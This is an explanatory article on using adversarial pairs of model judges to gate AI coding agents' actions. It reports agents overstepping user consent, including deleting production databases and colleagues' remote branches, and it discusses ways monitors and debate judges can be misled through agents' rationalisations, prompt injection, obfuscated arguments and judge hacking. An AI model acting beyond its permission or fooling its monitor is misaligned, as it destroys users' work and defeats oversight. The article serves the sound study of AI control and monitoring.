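# Adversarial pairs of model judges as gatekeepers for agent actions

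## How an agent's action is checked before it runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that act outside the conversation, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool (a *tool call*), the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in coding agents, which edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and operate other services over the network. Many calls only read something, but others delete a database or publish a file, and the loop has no general way to undo them.

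A *gate* checks an agent's proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. In the simplest automated gate, one model, the *single judge*, reads the proposed action and gives the verdict. An *adversarial pair* adds two more models. A *defender* argues for allowing the action, a *challenger* argues for blocking it, and then the judge decides. It is an open question whether the pair filters actions better than arrangements that use less compute. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which models answered questions or judged text and no agent acted.

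Checking an agent's actions before they run matters even when nobody intends harm. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent software and model on 2,208 variants of routine operations requests, with confirmation prompts switched off. Nearly all the requests were vague about the action or its target. In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on the combination, it changed an object the user had not meant or did more than the task required. They also cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

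Two error rates describe how well a gate works. The *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both are needed, since a gate that blocks everything has no false negatives. The rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 20 of them dangerous, and the gate has a false-negative rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The gate lets through about three dangerous calls and blocks the other 17, but it also blocks about 40 harmless ones. Most of its blocks are therefore mistakes, even though it blocks very few of the harmless calls.

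### Claude Code's auto mode

The rates in that example are real and come from auto mode, the gate in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code originally required the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users accepted 93% of these prompts and over time stopped paying close attention to them. They could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment), which needs configuring for each new capability, or by switching off permission checks. Auto mode delegates the approvals to a classifier, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

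Calls to read-only tools skip the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that the user can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier, which works in two stages. It first outputs a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

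The second stage examines only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release some of them but cannot catch dangerous actions the first stage missed. It therefore lowers the false-positive rate at the risk of raising the false-negative rate. In Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%.

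Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and the false-negative rate on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went past what the user would have approved. The 17% false-negative rate represents about nine of those 52 actions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30%. Each of the 52 was either refused by an employee at the time or flagged by someone afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

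The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because the classifier might believe the agent's rationalisations, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the step or that the target certainly belonged to the agent. Anthropic also removes the results that tools return, since these are the usual route for prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file hijack a model. Putting the prose and the results back made the classifier worse on the overeager cases. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen arrangement is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

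This result is awkward for adding advocates to a gate, because a defender's task is to write the sort of text that Anthropic removes. But Anthropic's comparison had no challenger, so it applies only to persuasion that goes unanswered.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes), the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as covering later actions of the same kind. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. To help much in these cases, a second model would have had to argue about how far the user's permission went, because the classifier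 had already recognised the danger.

Auto mode has changed since March, so the March rates describe an older version. Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier. An approval must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block because it names no branch. Auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

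### The same decision made by people

A gate with a 17% false-negative rate looks better when compared with the human approval it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that tested such approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

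Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped only 943. Fatigue partly explains the testers' low refusal rate, since they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

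Some features of the design favour the machine. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not theirs, and had less to lose than a developer working on a real project. The commands were clearly dangerous, while most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March involved the less clear-cut question of consent. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands and gives no false-positive rate for either side. Still, the testers behaved much like actual users, who by August were approving 97% of permission prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people do object when what they are shown is worth reading.

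Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect which users chose each one.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

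OpenAI released a similar gate for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval for any action that would cross its boundary. With Auto-review switched on, a separate Codex agent approves or refuses the action. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer is separate because the main agent has been trained to finish the task and may come to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action.

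In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if all of those requests were harmless, and users' approval is weak evidence of that because they approve nearly every prompt. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. That is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the two rates can't be used to rank the products because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

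According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The reviewer therefore has facts that Claude Code's classifier lacks, but it is also exposed to some of the agent's framing. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and do not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

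### One request under several protocols

Both products are single judges. A case from Anthropic's internal incident log shows what would change under other arrangements. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase. Local branches are on the user's machine, and remote branches are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

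Suppose the command names seven remote branches, none of which has had a new commit (a saved change) in ninety days. The listing the agent retrieved shows that the main branch already contains everything on five of them. The other two belong to a colleague and hold work that exists nowhere else on the server.

A single judge reads the request and the command. In the branch-cleanup case, Anthropic says the judge should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches, but a classifier may not reach that verdict reliably. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests, including branch cleanup. The gate let through 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and blocked 2 of 10 authorised ones. It rarely flagged the deletion of one precisely named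 branch, even the wrong one, but was more likely to scrutinise a command that deleted several remote branches at once. The paper warns against comparing its rates with Anthropic's 17%, because the counts are small and the test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

In a **majority vote**, several models, or several runs of one model, judge the deletion separately, and the most common verdict wins. With five voters, blocking the deletion takes three votes, or only one under a *veto rule*. The voters exchange no information, and if they all misread "clean up" as covering the server, counting their votes will not correct the mistake.

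In **consultancy**, one model argues for one answer and a judge decides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses this as the one-sided comparison for debate. In its basic version, the experimenters assign the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask the consultant questions. In *open consultancy*, the consultant picks the answer itself. In a gate, the natural consultant is the agent proposing to delete the branches. It would tell the judge that they are all ninety days old, but it might not mention the colleague unless the judge asked the right question.

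**Proposer-critic debate.** In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser form. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a critic reads the answer and states whether it agrees before any speeches begin. Both then speak in rounds, without seeing each other's speech for the current round, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer. Here the agent would defend the deletion and the critic would probably object. If the command had named only the five redundant branches, the critic could have agreed. Because the critic is free to agree, its objection carries some weight even before the judge reads the reasoning.

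**Adversarial pair.** Here the roles are fixed, as in Kenton and colleagues' standard debate, and the two answers are "allow" and "block". The defender might argue as follows:

> The user asked for old branches to be deleted, and all seven have been idle for ninety days. Five contain only work that is already in the main branch, and anyone with a copy of the other two can restore them. Stopping to ask about routine cleanup defeats the purpose of having an agent.

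The challenger might answer:

> The user never mentioned the server, and "clean up" often refers to local copies. Two of these branches belong to someone else and contain work missing from the main branch. Nobody has shown that another copy of that work exists. The user has not seen the list, and showing it would take a few seconds.

The challenger has the stronger argument here. But its role requires it to object, so it would also have objected to deleting the five redundant branches. The judge therefore has to assess an objection's content and give no weight to the fact that one was raised. An *evidence gate* replaces that assessment with a mechanical test, and a reviewer's objection is binding only if its evidence passes. The claim about unmerged work would stop the deletion if a command in git, the version-control program that stores the branches, confirmed it, but there is no such test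 for the claim about what "clean up" usually means.

What each model argues also depends on what it could read. The last column of the table assumes that the defender and the challenger could both read the agent's full record, except for its hidden reasoning.

| Fact in the branch case | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review's reviewer | Defender and challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
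| The delete command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The listing, with dates, owners and merge status | No | Yes, if included as relevant | Yes |
| The agent's stated reasons | No | Those shown to the user | Yes |
| Whether the user meant the server | No | No | No |

Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between tasks. In some, only the debaters can read the source text, and the judge relies on the passages they quote, which it can verify with a tool. In others, the judge has everything the debaters have, so they can contribute only reasoning. A pair that argued to auto mode's classifier would be in the first situation, because the classifier would learn about the colleague's two branches from the challenger and have no listing to check the claim against. If the judge already had the listing, the challenger could only draw attention to a line in it.

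The right decision in this case depends on the fact in the last row of the table, which no model in any of these protocols has. The defender and the challenger can each offer a reading of the request, but a judge that must choose between two answers, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, has to guess. A gate can also escalate, which here means asking the user whether to delete the remote branches.

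## The theoretical case for opposing advocates

The idea of having two models argue opposite sides before a judge comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. If people reward answers that look right to them, a model can learn to produce answers that merely look right. Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding the model for winning an argument against an equally strong opponent, with a person as judge.

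### The debate game

Two models receive a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false statement consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, a model that plays to win will learn to tell the truth, because a strong opponent would refute its lies and win. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and questions but not others. They hope that honesty is the stable outcome of the game, but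 they don't prove it. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the temperatures and the time of year, and each of those points has counterarguments too. The possible arguments form a tree that branches at every statement, and the debate follows a single path down it.

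The judge needs to see only one line of argument if both debaters play as well as possible. Alice raises her strongest objection to Bali, so if the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that she had no better one. For the same reason, a debater who drops one line of argument and starts another has admitted defeat. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but can read the final score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

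### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that answers yes or no in *polynomial time*. The number of steps H takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, whereas exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, would exceed this limit.

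Working alone, H can solve the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. If a model with unlimited computing power gives H a piece of evidence, x, H can also solve the problems in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, as with a very large sudoku. Evidence from one side is less useful for a claim about every possible reply, such as "no reply by the opponent beats this move".

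With an opponent, H can judge claims of that kind. Alice offers x, Bob offers the most damaging reply, y, and H reads both. Alice can win exactly when there is some x for which H answers yes whatever y Bob chooses. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Because Bob picks the most damaging reply, H can read that one reply and reach a verdict that covers every reply Bob could have made.

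Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀ to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The proof is two sentences long because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this alternating form.

Irving and colleagues give counting primes as one example, and a small version shows how the dispute narrows. There are 18 primes below 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19. In each round, Alice must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

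| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

Each time the range is halved, Alice's counts for the two halves have to add up to her false total, so at least one of them is false. After six rounds Alice is committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and Bob wins. The judge has done six additions and tested one number instead of 64. For all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds and the judge would still test only one number.

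*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar narrowing in software. One model writes a large code change, and a second model, the reviewer, claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an external library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, without having to understand the whole change.

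The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that H gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues therefore call their complexity results analogies. They list many ways real debates could fall short. A liar much stronger than its opponent might go unrefuted. Two debaters that learned to be honest might forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then benefit from lying again. A debate that follows a single line of argument may also handle conclusions badly when they rest on many pieces of weak evidence taken together.

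### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. That is easy with 64 numbers, but with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers no real debater could count the primes in each half. Bob might have good reason to think the total is false and still not know which half to dispute.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) encountered this difficulty when they ran debates between people before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano fixed several other weaknesses in the protocol but had no fix for this one, the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

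Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a number x, the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding them on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor x to say which. Whatever range Bob disputes, Alice's statement about it is probably true, so Bob's objection fails and the false argument survives.

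The example is artificial, because a judge could run the same fast test and skip the debate. But in it, the judge can no longer infer that an argument is sound from a strong opponent's failure to find a flaw, and debate depends on that inference. Distrusting every long argument would not solve the problem, since honest arguments can be just as long and would lose too.

### Two repairs and their conditions

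*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater, Alice, must write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Any error must therefore appear in a step that the other debater, Bob, can challenge. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by working through the steps, which takes computation roughly proportional to the argument's length. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest side can win with polynomial computation even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

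A second version allows for human judges who disagree. Alice attaches a probability to each uncertain step. For instance, when reviewing research on caffeine and learning, she might exclude a study as flawed and put the chance that a person would agree at 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The debaters also generate random numbers jointly. This prevents a problem Irving and colleagues had pointed out, that if a process involves chance, a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely unlikely.

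The second version works well only if small changes in the judgements have little effect on the conclusion. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must shift by at most K times δ, where K is small. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and does not otherwise depend on the length of the argument. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the 2023 protocol require tens of millions of samples of the disputed judgement, so the theorem shows how the number of judgements grows but doesn't give a practical total.

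The harder condition is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form that a model can follow, but too long for any model to produce in a form that a person can check. For the code change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. She could avoid this work by expanding only the disputed parts, but that brings back the step-by-step splitting that lets her hide an error.

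**Prover-estimator debate.** The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues still splits claims but no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. In each round, Alice earns a reward proportional to the error or inconsistency in Bob's probabilities, but only if she predicted its direction correctly.

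Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can still win without finding the flaw. He gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't gain much from this, because whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is only ten percentage points off. If Alice hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Bob also estimates the ten subclaims jointly, so he can state that exactly one is false and that the whole claim therefore fails.

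For an honest Alice to win, the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε, where ρ is a modest number. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If each subclaim fails 1% of the time and no two fail together, the conclusion fails 10% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. That claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Scientific and legal arguments that combine a lot of evidence may be stable in this sense, but a mathematical proof in which every step is essential is not.

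When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even if the claim is true. Without stability, Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice on average, using computation comparable to Alice's. For a gate in which the defender plays Alice, rejecting true claims is the safer way to fail because it raises the false-positive rate without changing the false-negative rate.

These guarantees have practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy but constructs that strategy using the true answers, so training would have to find it some other way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

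### Judges with predictable errors

Both repairs tolerate a slow judge, and doubly-efficient debate also tolerates an inconsistent one. Neither guarantee covers a judge who reliably gets certain questions wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains why this matters even if such questions are rare.

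A judge might answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly but always get the remaining 1% wrong. Asking again would average out random errors, but not these. In a debate, the debaters' arguments determine which question the judge finally has to answer, so a debater trained to win could learn to steer towards the 1%. An honest opponent may know that the judge's answer is wrong but have no reply that the judge would accept.

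UK AISI suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction, ε, of all questions, so that Alice wins only with arguments that would hold up despite that many errors. But the fraction has to be defined over a particular mix of questions, and UK AISI concedes that trained debaters could produce a mix very different from the one used to test the judge. A commenter added that if Bob picks the questions after seeing what the debate is about, he could use all of his overrides on the few answers that decide it, and even a sound argument would lose.

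Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. They call this *judge hacking* and suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. This account of their argument comes from the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026).

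A jury can leave a dishonest debater far fewer weaknesses to exploit than a single judge would. If five judges each get 1% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about one question in 100,000. Five copies of one judge would share the same errors, so the majority would still be wrong on one question in a hundred.

Even a diverse jury has some weaknesses, and a capable debater would search for them. Voudouris and co-authors therefore argue that a jury's performance on the worst claims a debater could reach matters more than its average performance, and they warn about biases that jurors share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that juries of models from different families still did worse than they would if their errors were independent, so combining different models may give much less protection than that assumption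 implies. In a first test by Carro and colleagues, no arrangement of several model judges significantly improved the group's accuracy.

### Two prompted models and one tool call

An adversarial pair in a gate usually consists of prompted models with no training in debate. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. For a system that acts in the world, they would hold a debate for each action during training, after which the model could act without one. Doubly-efficient debate continues after training, with no human judge. One model's output stands unless the other points out a flaw, which is close to a gate in which one trained critic has a veto.

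Without the training, the judge can infer much less from what a debater leaves out. In the branch-cleanup case, if a perfect challenger didn't mention the colleague's unmerged work, that would be good evidence that no such work existed, but a prompted challenger may simply have overlooked the listing. Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters were prompted, distinguish their protocol from the theoretical ones. Training has its own problems when the judge is a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the task, although training models against each other reduced the problem.

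Fixed roles are another departure from the debate Irving and colleagues proposed, in which both debaters choose their answers and can give the same one, so neither has to lie. In an adversarial pair, one side always has to argue for the wrong verdict. This does little damage if lies are harder to defend than to refute, and Irving and colleagues also assigned one honest and one dishonest role in their experiment. But the gate then depends heavily on that claim being true for its judge.

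Their experiment also had a safeguard that a gate may lack. The debaters argued about which digit an image showed and could reveal some of its pixels to the judge, but could not invent any. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the context revealed to the judge cannot be false. Auto mode's classifier would have no such guarantee about the branches.

Some of the theory carries over more easily. Running the same model in both roles makes the advocates roughly equal in strength. Obfuscation is also less of a danger when the case for an action is short. If the defender says that the main branch already contains everything on all seven branches, the challenger can refute this by naming one exception, which a judge with the listing can look up. Obfuscation is a greater danger with an installation script that runs thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, because the challenger may have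 good reason to suspect the script but be unable to find the harmful line.

The guarantees also apply on average across many cases, while a gate exists to catch rare ones. Under its assumptions, prover-estimator debate trains Alice to answer correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε over the questions it is given, which is more than 99.5% when ε is 0.001. For the agent with 20 dangerous calls in 10,000, this standard allows nearly 50 wrong verdicts, which could include all 20 dangerous calls.

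## What prosecution and defence can and cannot teach

The debate theorems assume that both debaters search well and play to win. Economists who study courts instead ask why anyone would look for evidence, and psychologists have tested trial procedures and assigned dissent on people. Much of this work compares *adversarial* procedures, in which the opposing parties make their cases to a neutral judge, with *inquisitorial* procedures, in which the judge relies on a neutral investigation. The nearest equivalents in a gate are an adversarial pair and a single judge that can look things up.

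### Why one investigator may stop looking

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best-known economic argument for partisans. Its core is a small model, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and then extends. A decision maker can adopt A, adopt B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. Looking for either reason takes an investigator effort worth K and turns up hard evidence with probability x. The decision maker adopts A or B if there is evidence only for that option, and keeps the status quo if there is evidence for both or for neither.

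An investigator's pay can depend only on the decision, because no outsider can verify how hard the investigator looked or what they found. This is a problem when one investigator covers both sides, because two conflicting findings cancel out and lead to the same decision, and so the same pay, as finding nothing.

Suppose an advocate for A earns w if the decision maker adopts A. The advocate collects only if this search succeeds and the rival's fails, which has probability x(1 − x), and so will search if

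x(1 − x)w ≥ K.

A single investigator who earns w for either A or B, and nothing for the status quo, collects with probability x after searching one side and 2x(1 − x) after searching both. The second search adds only x(1 − 2x) to the chance of payment, so it is worth making only if

x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

For example, suppose each search costs $24 and succeeds 40% of the time. Each advocate must be offered $100, because they collect it only 24% of the time and so earn $24 on average, just enough to cover the search. A single investigator offered $100 would search one side and stop, because a second search would raise the chance of payment only from 40% to 48%, which is worth $8 but costs $24. The payment would have to rise to $300 to make the second search worthwhile, and the decision maker would then spend $144 on average, compared with $48 for two advocates. If searches succeed half the time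 or more, no payment of this kind works. Even at $300, an investigator who sees the first result before starting the second search would stop after finding evidence for one side, because finding evidence for the other would forfeit the payment.

Little of this applies to a prompted model, which isn't paid. An operator can tell one model to look for reasons to allow an action and then for reasons to block it, and can read the log to confirm that it did both. The problem could return if training rewarded a reviewer for reaching a particular verdict rather than the right one.

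### What a party's silence reveals

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who can conceal information but not falsify it. As Beniers and colleagues summarise the result, a sophisticated decision maker understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. An unsophisticated one learns only what somebody reports, so benefits from hearing parties with conflicting interests. In the branch-cleanup case, only a sophisticated judge would ask why the agent had given the branches' ages but not their owners.

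*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) gives a stronger result. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because it lets the arbitrator allocate the *burden of proof* effectively. The burden of proof determines who loses when neither side has proved its case.

Suppose a gate's defender can prove a harmless action harmless 90% of the time, its challenger can prove a dangerous action dangerous 30% of the time, and neither can prove anything false. Neither will then offer proof for 10% of harmless actions and 70% of dangerous ones, so silence from both multiplies the odds that the action is dangerous by seven. The judge should count that silence against the defender, who is more likely than the challenger to have proof when right. If the two rates were swapped, the same silence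 would divide those odds by seven.

Raising the defender's rate from 90% to 95% would double the effect of silence, from seven to fourteen. The 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* reports a similar pattern in Shin's model, where each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. Improving the arbitrator's own information does not bring increasing returns.

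People may not reason this way. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, studied cases where the proceedings failed to reveal the decisive facts. Their decision makers did not draw the inferences that Shin postulated, and those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the money at stake equally. A gate has no such middle option when an agent asks to delete a branch, so its operator would do better to state in the judge's instructions which side loses when neither has proof.

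In other disputes everyone has the same facts but disagrees about what they mean, as with the phrase "clean up old branches". *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence. If the court can tell perfectly which is more likely, both parties offer the most likely interpretation, since any exaggeration would lose to a more accurate rival. If the court makes errors, both parties exaggerate, and its decisions are biased in favour of the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation.

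In their formula, a party whose interpretation has likelihood L₁ beats a rival with likelihood L₂ with probability L₁^λ / (L₁^λ + L₂^λ), where λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. An interpretation four times as likely as its rival wins 94% of the time when λ is 2, 80% when λ is 1, and only half the time when λ is 0. The bias disappears as the court improves or the evidence grows. So if the judge is weak and the record is short, asking a neutral model what the user probably meant could work better than hearing two advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also found a trade-off between a court that weighs each side's most favourable evidence and one that takes a neutral average, with neither doing better in all cases.

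### Experiments on trial procedure

Few experiments directly compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier ones, all about how well each procedure finds facts. In the oldest, from 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind biased people against one party and then asked them to act as judges. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of such experiments, Engel (2022) reports that these judges showed less bias under the adversarial procedure than under the inquisitorial one. This supports using an adversarial pair when the judge has an unwanted bias, such as a habit of trusting the agent.

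The same researchers then studied advocates in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend after the friend knocked him down. The only issue was self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, with each additional fact costing more, and then chose which ones to send to the judge. Half represented a client and would earn more if the verdict was favourable. The others were told to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. The experimenters also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25, 50 or 75%.

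The partisans bought significantly more facts than the neutral students only when the evidence was against their client, about 26 on average compared with 20. They also sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their client.

Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what mixture of facts a judge would receive. Two neutral attorneys passed on roughly the mixture they had found. Two opposing partisans did the same when the evidence was balanced, but they turned a 25–75 split into about 36–64, because the side with fewer favourable facts had searched harder. When one attorney was partisan and the other neutral, the mixture always shifted towards the partisan's client, for example from 50–50 to 60–40 and from 75–25 to 88–12. The judge received about the same number of different facts from every pairing.

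An adversarial pair, then, may make the weaker case look stronger than it is. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so the challenger will usually have the weaker case, and the false-positive rate will probably rise. For a plainly dangerous action, the same effect would help the defender. Lind and colleagues also found that when the early facts are unrepresentative, the losing side's extra search partly corrects them, whereas neutral investigators pass the error on. This correction requires advocates who can find more facts. The experiment also measured only what reached the judge, so it can't show which procedure produces more correct verdicts.

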